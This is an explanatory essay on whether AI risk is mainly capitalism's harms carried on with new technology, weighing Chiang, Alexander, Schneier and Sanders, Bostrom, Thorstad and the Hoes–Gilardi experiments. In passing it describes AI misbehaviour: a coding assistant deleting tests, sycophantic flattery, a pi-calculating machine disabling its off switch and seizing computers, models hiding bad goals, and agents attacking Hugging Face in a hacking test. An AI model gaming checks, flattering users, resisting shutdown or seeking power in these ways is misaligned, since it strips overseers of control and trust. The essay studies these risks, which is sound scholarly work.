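# Is AI risk a continuation of capitalism's harms? The claim, its critics, and where the two concerns meet

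## The dispute and the five claims inside it

In an interview on 30 March 2021, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) still quote the remark because it sums up one side of a long dispute. People on that side hold what this report calls the continuation view, that the dangers of AI are mainly the familiar harms of capitalism carried on with a new technology. Their critics hold what it calls the distinct-risk view, that advanced AI brings dangers of its own, which would remain under any economic system.

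In the exchange printed in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang's interesting thoughts about AI* (2021), Klein asked what was behind the worry, among people who expect a superintelligent, self-replicating AI, that "it's going to kill us all". He was not asking about jobs or prices. Chiang thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world ran on the principles of Denmark, with health care and childcare for everyone and perhaps a basic income. In the longer extract in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he says that corporations use technology to cut costs by laying people off, and that nothing in the technology requires this. He thought people in a Denmark-like world could judge a technology on its merits, but he did not claim that every technology would be benign there.

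Chiang answered a question about extinction mostly by talking about layoffs. A Danish welfare state would do a great deal for people who lose their jobs to AI, but it couldn't help anyone an AI killed. Chiang had other reasons for setting extinction aside. He expected software to advance slowly, from the level of an amoeba to that of an ant, then a mouse, then a dog. He had also written a New Yorker article against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design better and better programs without end. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker* summarises it. If he is right about that, something other than the danger itself must explain the fear of extinction, and capitalism is a candidate. But if he is wrong, his remark does nothing to show that the danger is smaller.

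The usual reply is that ownership makes no difference to the worst case. A system that pursues something its makers never intended would be just as dangerous if a government ministry had built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years, give the bluntest version of this reply in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone to die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning, in which ownership plays no part. Engineers create a large model by running an optimisation procedure over trillions of words, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers,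 and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do. Training selects for success, so the model comes to act as though it wanted to succeed, much as a chess program acts as though it wanted to win. What it ends up pursuing may differ from what its trainers intended, just as evolution selected human beings for reproduction and they ended up craving ice cream.

Kraus finds the case unproven. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to make a superintelligence pursue what people intend, whether a system with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. The last question makes economics relevant again, because it includes how carefully companies test their models and how governments react to early accidents.

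### The terms, and who builds the systems

*Capitalism* is an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets and run them for profit in competitive markets. For example, a chipmaker sells to whichever laboratory pays most. An *externality* is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides on it, as when a new data centre pushes up its neighbours' electricity bills. A *race* is a rivalry in which whoever spends more on safety risks losing to whoever spends less. Two developers are in a race if both would like three more months of testing but release now because the other might. Two air forces can be in the same position, so a race does not need a market.

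*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. For example, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the AI systems they depend on. A country has gone some way towards this if its power grid would collapse when operators shut down the AI that balances it, even if the AI has never disobeyed anyone. *Superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A system would qualify if it outdid the best physicists, generals and lawyers at their own work, but not if it only beat every grandmaster at chess. MIRI uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires AI to substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

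In 2026, a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders in the United States, and Chinese companies are a few months behind. The money comes from investors, the profits of older technology businesses and, increasingly, customers. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, said they feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI. They argue that the same market incentives then came to drive both new companies. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so its maker has little time to earn the money back. Schneier and Sanders add that open-source and Chinese rivals give similar models away. The potential revenue is large, however. Transformer's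 *Think people hate AI now?* says Anthropic reportedly planned to tell Wall Street that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion, a figure based on all the paid work the company believes its models could capture.

### Five claims

People who argue over Chiang's remark tend to run together five claims.

1. Motive: people who fear AI really fear capitalism.
2. Likeness: corporations already are misaligned superintelligences.
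3. Cause: profit and competition are the main source of the danger.
4. Remedy: changing the economic rules would remove most of the danger.
5. Priority: talk of superintelligence draws attention from present harms.

Any one of the five claims can be true while the other four are false. In a world where all five were false, people would fear AI because it may kill them, companies would behave nothing like it, the danger would come from training methods, no economic reform would affect that danger, and newspapers would cover present and future harms equally well. If the only change to that world were that most people who feared "AI" meant layoffs, the claim about motive would become true, but the machines would be just as dangerous. If the only change were that companies pursued profit the way a misaligned system pursues its goal, the claim that the two are alike would become true, but AI systems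 would still go wrong because of their training.

If profit had instead driven developers to release unsafe models, and the models had since copied themselves to computers all over the world, profit would be the cause, but changing the economic rules would not remove the models. The remedy claim can also be true on its own. Even if training methods are at fault, investors may stop funding dangerous models if courts can bankrupt any developer whose model does harm. Similarly, lead is poisonous because of its chemistry, but a tax can still drive it out of petrol. The priority claim doesn't depend on the cause either, since an editor may drop a story about a faulty welfare algorithm to make room for one about superintelligence, whoever is to blame for either problem.

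Writers combine these claims in ways that don't fit neatly into two camps. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepted the claim about likeness but rejected the one about motive. His Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answered a 2017 essay in which Chiang had made both claims. Alexander agreed that corporations and superintelligences would be similar, as two kinds of "non-human optimizers", but denied that the similarity is reassuring. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he argued, yet nobody concludes that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, by a left-wing journalist, gives a similar response to friends who call capitalism "the real misaligned superintelligence", describing the comparison as "not exactly reassuring".

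People on the left who blame capitalism for AI's harms also disagree about the remedy. In 2018 the Chinese legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted in Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (2022), predicted that AI under market forces would produce mass unemployment and an oligopoly of data billionaires. He offered China's socialist market economy as a possible solution. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) starts from a similar diagnosis, calling AI "a machine for shifting income and power from labor to capital". But it rejects Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put half of the companies' stock into a public fund, and argues for a socialist movement against AI instead.

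Klein amended Chiang's claim twice in a later column, reprinted in Portside's *Is Fear of AI Really Fear of Capitalism?* He added that there is plenty to worry about when the state controls technology, and he proposed that most fears about capitalism are really fears about "our inability to regulate capitalism". With the second change, the remedy becomes more competent government rather than a different economic system. Klein pointed out that air travel and food are mostly safe in market economies because the state made the sellers keep them safe.

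The priority claim often comes from people who do not dismiss the long-term danger. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but that superintelligence receives outsized attention while highly capable models already need urgent governance. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but that developers who want superintelligence must eventually face the existential ones. This ranking depends on its forecast that companies are not very close to a system that could threaten humanity. Someone who expects such a system within a few years could accept the rest of the argument and still put existential risks first.

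Some critics belong on neither side. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* cites left-wing writers who think AI barely works, among them the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls it a "spicy autocomplete machine". Their view is hard to reconcile with the continuation view, because a technology has to work reasonably well before owners can use it to take income and power from workers on a large scale.

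Most recent writing focuses on the claim about cause, which is also the vaguest. In *Most AI Problems Are Really Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier says of many people's problems with AI, "They're capitalism problems." The economist Maximilian Kasy argues that the fundamental conflicts over AI are among humans with divergent interests, and Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book, calls this reframing "almost self-evidently correct". That judgment is very nearly right about who gains and who loses from automation. But loss of control is a different danger, and a cause that explains most of automation's unequal effects may explain little of it, because people with divergent interests can still share an interest in being able to switch an AI system off.

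Other proposed causes have little to do with profit. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the laboratories' ideological commitment to superintelligence, which he thinks keeps them from making reforms that a sensible industry would make. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, says the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would bring and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. On that account, even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous, because some people will ask it to do harmful things.

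### What it means to call profit the cause

A *necessary* cause is one without which the harm cannot happen, as a fire cannot burn without oxygen. A *sufficient* cause brings about the harm whatever else is true, as a large enough dose of cyanide kills even a healthy person. A *contributing* cause makes the harm more likely without being necessary or sufficient, as smoking does for heart disease. A single reckless state programme is enough to show that profit is not necessary for dangerous technology, and it is also fairly easy to show that profit contributes to it. Both claims can be true, so two people can each prove one of them and still wrongly believe that they disagree.

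In an invented example, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within some fixed period is 10% when companies race each other for profit, 8% when states race each other and nobody seeks a profit, and 3% when nobody races, as with a single public project that can take its time. Removing profit from the market race lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and removing the rivalry as well lowers it by another 5. The last 3 points remain even for a patient builder, because nobody knows how to build safe AI reliably, so they can be attributed to the technology.

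On these numbers, profit contributes to the risk, but it is neither necessary for a catastrophe, since states reach 8% without it, nor sufficient, since nine market races in ten end without one. Whether "profit and competition" are the main source of the risk depends on whose competition is meant. Together they account for 7 of the 10 points, so the claim about cause is true. But 5 of those 7 points come from rivalry, which states can have without markets. A reform that abolished profit but left states racing would lower the risk only from 10% to 8%, so the claim about remedy would be false if the reform stopped there. Both kinds of rivalry are present in 2026. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with only financial and physical constraints on either.

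Another weakness of the split into 2, 5 and 3 is that it depends on the order in which we remove the causes. The calculation above removed profit first. Removing rivalry first requires a fourth number, the risk from a for-profit company with no rivals, which we can't work out from the other three. The table tries three invented values for this number and shows how many percentage points each cause receives.

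| Risk from a profit-seeking monopoly | Profit removed first | Rivalry removed first |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | profit 2, rivalry 5 | rivalry 7, profit 0 |
| 5% | profit 2, rivalry 5 | rivalry 5, profit 2 |
| 7% | profit 2, rivalry 5 | rivalry 3, profit 4 |

Only the middle row gives the same shares whichever cause is removed first, because there the two causes simply add up (3 + 2 + 5 = 10). In the top row, profit does harm only through competition. A monopolist with no challengers is as careful as a public project, and 2 of the 10 points require both profit and rivalry, so they are attributed to whichever is removed first. In the bottom row, the monopolist is careless even without competition. That could easily happen because a catastrophe is an externality. The company would bear a small part of the loss and save the whole cost of the precautions. Here the two causes overlap, and each looks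 smaller when it is removed first, because the other would still do some of the same damage.

Removing the technology first eliminates all 10 points, because there can be no AI catastrophe without AI. The technology is a necessary cause, and its "share" of 3 is only what remains after every other cause on the list is gone. Averaging over all orders, a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a coalition, would give a single set of shares. A legislature would learn little from them, because what a reform achieves depends on which other causes are still in place. The useful estimate is how much a particular change would reduce risk in particular circumstances, and to make it people have to turn to models of races, to history and to experiments on AI systems.

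### An attempt to draw the line

In August 2026, Schneier and Nathan Sanders tried to sort AI's problems into technological and capitalist ones in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. The technological problems they list are that AI systems lack context, mix up facts and fall for stupid tricks. The capitalist ones are whether AI benefits people broadly, who bears its energy costs, what it does to the environment and whether it takes content and revenue from publishers. Their best example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could free the doctor to spend more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times the patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens.

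The method works well there because the technology stays fixed while the incentive varies. It works in a similar way for their example of Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower. Apertus is decent evidence that the disputes over stolen text and dirty electricity come from choices about how to build AI and who pays for it. As they say, the technology doesn't require developers to constantly retrain models at the largest possible scale or run them on every web search.

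Sycophancy is harder to classify. A sycophantic model flatters its users and tells them what they want to hear, even when it is untrue or bad for them. Schneier and Sanders class this as a technological problem, but write that developers "choose to train models that please users with flattery". If developers choose it, it is not an unavoidable result of the technology. By the standard Schneier and Sanders apply to the doctor's managers, sycophancy ought to count as a capitalist problem.

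Flattery could begin as an accident of training and persist because it is profitable, so moving it to the other category does not quite settle the matter either. A public laboratory with no profit motive would also get a flatterer, without anyone having wanted one, if it tuned its model on users' ratings and users rated agreeable answers highly. And even if there were a cheap and reliable method for training the flattery out, a company that earns more the longer people chat would have a reason not to use it.

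Even then, much depends on how the company earns its money. Klein wrote in his Portside column that he would feel better about an AI helper he paid for monthly than about one that seemed free but sold his data and manipulated his behaviour. A company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals loses customers if its model agrees with every mistaken doctor, so it has much less incentive to flatter than the company behind the seemingly free helper, though both are capitalist businesses.

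The same mixture appears in the technological problems that companies have largely solved. Schneier and Sanders say that models now use the web and email more easily, and keep better within their guardrails, because the giant developers made these improvements a priority. Customers pay for an assistant that can do those things. Market incentives therefore influence which technical faults companies fix, sometimes to the benefit of safety. Schneier and Sanders partly concede this when they write that capitalism steers technology, which in turn steers markets, but they still want to treat capitalism and technology as independent choices.

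Loss of control appears on neither of their lists, and the remark about guardrails is the closest they come to mentioning it. A failure of training to give a system the intended goals would presumably count as technological, and a decision to release the system anyway because a rival was weeks behind would count as capitalist. The catastrophe might require both. Licensed data and hydropower would not make a superintelligent Apertus any easier to switch off. Nielsen's danger also fits the scheme poorly, because it requires neither a technical fault nor a greedy owner. A reader made the same objection in a comment under the essay, arguing that skill at hacking or at making bioweapons is dangerous in anyone's hands and that the freely available Chinese models whose success the essay cites would spread it.

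Schneier and Sanders use their division to argue for taxes, antitrust enforcement and wider corporate duties, and they conclude that society should steer AI rather than slow it down. That inference is reasonable for the problems they attribute to capitalism, but it does not apply to a danger they left out of the division.

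## Is fear of AI really fear of capitalism?

Chiang had argued the same point at length a little over three years before his interview with Klein, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News. The essay began with a story that Elon Musk had told Vanity Fair earlier that year. In the story, an AI given the job of picking strawberries redesigns itself to pick more of them, and in the end it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. The AI bears no malice, and extinction is only a side effect. Most people find the story absurd, and Chiang asked why so many technologists take it seriously.

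He says the strawberry picker does what every tech start-up wishes it could do. It pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, grows exponentially and destroys its competitors until it has a monopoly. Superintelligence is such a vague idea, he argues, that one could imagine it "taking almost any form with equal justification". It might be a kindly genie that solves all the world's problems, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for people to understand. In his view, people in Silicon Valley imagine it as unchecked capitalism because that is what they know, and Bill Gates and Musk assume that a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves. He concludes that the fear is a projection and that the technologists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

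Most of this argument depends on the premise about vagueness. If every form of superintelligence were equally likely, there would be no technical reason to expect the strawberry picker, and we would need a psychological explanation for why clever people expect it. The psychology hardly matters if there is a technical reason, and running a ruthless company might even make someone quicker to notice a real danger.

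### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's 2018 reply on Slate Star Codex focused on the claims that the feared AI resembles capitalism and that the fear is a projection. He argued that two things can resemble each other and both be real, as stars and fusion power plants are. Astronomers were unsure for a long time whether black holes existed, he wrote, but nobody thought it relevant to tell them that the real black hole was the Pentagon budget.

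Alexander, a psychiatrist, is wary of diagnosing projection even in patients. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must unconsciously hate them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. He then invents similar diagnoses for physicists. In one, Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because superstars like him helped science departments take money that should have gone to the humanities. In another, nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because they had lived through a chain of events that led from a laboratory discovery to two destroyed cities. Black holes and chain reactions both exist, which shows that a story of projection can be told as easily about a true belief as about a false one, so the story is not evidence either way.

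Alexander also disputes that the worry began with the tycoons. He traces it to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Alexander compares Chiang's argument to saying that concern about global warming must come from people in Hollywood feeling guilty about harassment there, because film stars talk about global warming.

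If Alexander has the history right, the habits of tech founders can't explain where the idea came from, though they may explain why founders liked it. A subtler version of Chiang's charge survives, because some of the early theory borrowed its picture of a rational agent from economics. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) predicts in its abstract that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions", which are rules that give every outcome a score. This picture may have entered AI theory without any influence from tech founders. Its origin doesn't settle whether real AI systems will fit it, which depends on the systems themselves.

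A believer's motives matter only when we have nothing but the believer's word. If someone fears AI solely because Musk does, an explanation of why Musk would fear it whether or not it was dangerous should weaken that person's fear, but it doesn't weaken an argument that anyone can check.

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had misread the essay. One of them, komponisto, read Chiang as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that tech billionaires think AI is dangerous. That argument would count against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes the opposite. This reading fits most of the essay and makes it a better one. But Chiang also wrote that the fears, though "probably genuine", need not reflect a real threat, and that nobody needs to worry about Google's DeepMind research division. His technical evidence was thin. He said that the methods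 used by AlphaGo Zero, a program that had just taught itself to play the board game Go better than anyone, were no help in the physical world, and that a robot that could scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen was still a long way off.

### Why a harmless goal may not be enough

Another reader, Sniffnoy, pointed out that Alexander never answered the premise about vagueness. Alexander replied that he would answer an argument about AI itself when Chiang made one, and linked to an older set of questions and answers. Sniffnoy noted that Chiang had already made one, in the sentence about the genie and the mathematician.

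The usual answer to that claim comes from Bostrom (2012), who defends two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. The thesis bears on a puzzle in Chiang's essay: why would a machine cleverer than any human never step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea? On Bostrom's account, it might ask that constantly, but a machine built to pick strawberries would judge the plan by how many strawberries it produced.

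The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue them. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro had earlier described such tendencies as "drives" that will be present unless designers counteract them.

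Bostrom's example is an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, which is close to Chiang's harmless mathematician. Suppose the machine would calculate 1,000 digits if left alone, but there is a 20% chance that its owners will switch it off halfway through. Its expected output is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 900 digits. If it could disable the switch and seize enough computers to double its speed, it would calculate 2,000. The calculation is the same for theorems or strawberries. The goal is dangerous because having more computers and no off switch helps achieve it, and this is true of most goals, including many that sound harmless.

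Bostrom went further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, arguing that instrumental convergence gives us reason to think that existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Gallow quotes this claim in *Instrumental Convergence?* and tests it using decision theory.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks the argument fails at this last step. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even if power would be useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

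The pi machine can illustrate his objection too. Suppose it also counts people's loss of control as equal to losing 1,200 digits. Taking over is now worth only 2,000 − 1,200 = 800 digits, which is less than the 900 it can expect if it behaves, so it leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 1,100 digits would have the same effect, but the penalty needed rises with the size of the prize. If taking over would bring a million digits, the penalty would have to exceed 999,100. Bostrom expects the prize to be huge, because a mature superintelligence could send self-copying probes to other stars using few resources. A rule against taking over that no number of digits could outweigh would solve the problem if developers knew how to train a system to keep it.

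Thorstad doubts that developers will build anything so badly misaligned. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such requests, contrary to the assumption behind many older examples of misaligned AI. But the answer is weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. A system with bad goals could give the same answer because, as Thorstad notes, it might have an incentive to hide them.

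Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical version is more convincing. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seemed to show that most goals give an agent reason to stay switched on. In a much simplified version, an agent can end up in any of five states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign five different rewards to the states at random, the off state gets the best reward only one time in five. Thorstad points out that the same method can give a comforting result. If we replace the off state with 96 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever, one of those states gets the best reward 96 times in 100. By that reasoning, most superintelligent machines would end up counting sheep. Training also doesn't assign goals at random, so counting the possible goals of each kind is weak evidence of which goals real systems will have.

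Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not help much in predicting behaviour, except for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom similarly exempted from the claim agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources or that face equally strong rivals. The argument therefore applies more to superintelligence than to weaker systems. It refutes Chiang's premise, since his mathematician could be dangerous for the same reason as the strawberry picker. But it does not establish that catastrophe is the default, because that depends on what training puts into the system besides the goal.

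### The charge of hype

Chiang rejected the more cynical explanation, which he found tempting, that Google and Facebook were spreading fear of superintelligence to distract people from the sale of their data. If they were, he argued, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg was "actually pretty complacent about AI".

Other critics are less forgiving. The best known are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a 2023 article by Bender and Hanna for the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from harms that people can already demonstrate and suits the interests of technology companies.

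The charge is most plausible when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. A company that warns that its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning does the company little harm as long as no law follows, and it shifts attention from what the product has already done to what its successor might do in five years. Some critics add that large companies would welcome rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford. These incentives can shape what a company says even when its people are sincere, because it has more reason to publicise some of their beliefs than others. The incentives were unusually strong in September 2026 because, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

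The computer scientist Cal Newport also thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but he believes the people telling it are sincere. In his view, nobody knows how to build such a machine, or even whether one is possible, and the idea that AI systems will program their own successors has been around since the 1960s. He worries about how people behave when they believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills. Newport compares the experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He accepts that the coming share sale may have added pressure, but conversations with people connected to the companies have persuaded him that ideology matters more.

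Newport's account of the motives is more believable than his confidence about the technology. A reader replied that the best models scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Solving puzzles is not the same as superintelligence, but anyone who says the necessary breakthroughs are "many, many" steps away should explain why such fast progress isn't a sign of them.

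The charge that AI warnings are hype is hard to apply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes Hubinger as saying that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is more than 10%, and that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low. Coxon told CNN that they pose no risk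 of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

Coxon gave up money to say this, so it is hard to believe he was promoting Anthropic's shares. He kept his shares in OpenAI, a former employer, but he attacked OpenAI as well. This doesn't show that his forecast is right, because people also give up money for false beliefs. His testimony is better evidence of what researchers inside the companies believe, which the hype charge disputes. It is more limited on whether competition weakens safety, because he told Mills that he feared Anthropic would compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors but had not seen it do so.

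Even some writers who are hostile to AI companies reject the hype explanation. Jonathan Cook, a left-wing journalist, argues that the companies tried to keep their recent accidents quiet and had lobbied hard against the laws that these accidents have now made more likely. He adds that news of runaway agents was frightening investors just as Anthropic prepared an offering at a $2 trillion valuation. He suspects that the companies' chief executives now speak of caution to calm politicians and stop worried researchers from leaving. According to Fortune, Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, a result that companies would not usually want from their advertising. Cook nonetheless calls superintelligence a possible "red herring", because he says billionaires can wreck societies with the AI they already have.

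### The charge of distraction

Cook's red herring claim is about which risks deserve priority, and it could be true even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere. In 2023 the editors of Nature asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from the House of Lords that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The article also argues that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk draws investment into the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries, and describes this as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

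Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such warnings distract the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, or how serious they would be.

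As one would expect, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If such warnings also distract people from immediate harms, they should have lowered the ratings of those harms. The table shows how much those ratings differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

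| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How serious would they be? | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
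| How serious would they be? | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is a fall. It is not trivial, at almost half a point on a ten-point scale, and it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But it disappeared in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each participant about every harm instead of one picked at random. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for ordinary readers. But an experiment in which people spend a few minutes with five headlines can't measure the effect of years of such coverage.

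A bigger limitation is that the experiments studied individuals, while the critics were mostly worried about institutions. A person can rate extinction higher on a questionnaire without rating biased algorithms lower, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

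Extinction warnings haven't been very good at capturing the public's attention, if that is their purpose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, while warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have a practical interest in what works. Their paper came out ten months before Coxon's posts, which reached far more people than most such warnings.

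Researchers could test the claim about institutions by counting the hearings, grants and regulators' staff hours that go to welfare algorithms, working conditions and fraud in the weeks after those posts. They could then compare these counts with those from before September 2026. A fall would support the critics, particularly if the time and money had gone to superintelligence. If work on both those problems and superintelligence grew, the two worries would not be competing for a fixed amount of attention.

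## Are corporations already misaligned superintelligences?

Before Chiang compared companies with runaway machines, Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had argued that corporations are literally artificial intelligences. His 2012 paper, *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, uses a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent, which is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A large corporation meets this definition. It has goals, makes plans, and stores what it knows in files and in its employees' heads. Kuipers argues that it is also a separate agent from even its most powerful member, since Apple was able to fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. A corporation also has no natural lifespan, so it can collect compound interest for longer than any human and spend the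 money on influencing the laws that restrain it.

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross took up the idea in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig that Boing Boing (2017) covered approvingly. He called corporations "very old, very slow AI's". He was making fun of Elon Musk's fear of the paperclip maximiser, a version of the strawberry picker that turns everything into paperclips. He said Musk already ran several such machines. Whether a company makes electric cars, beer or life insurance, it also has an unstated goal of bringing in revenue, because without revenue it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. It usually gets the money by selling things people want, but sometimes it changes the world around it so that the money comes in anyway, as when carmakers lobby for laws that favour cars over buses and trams.

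In *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. The title refers to an internet joke that draws chatbots as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, behind a smiling mask. Farrell and Shalizi reply that people have lived among such monsters for centuries. Farrell's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) gives the example of a battery maker who doesn't need to know how lithium is mined, only what it costs. The price condenses more knowledge than one mind could hold, much as a language model condenses a vast amount of text. *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), by the economist Brad DeLong, uses the term "slow-AI" for markets, bureaucracies and democracies.

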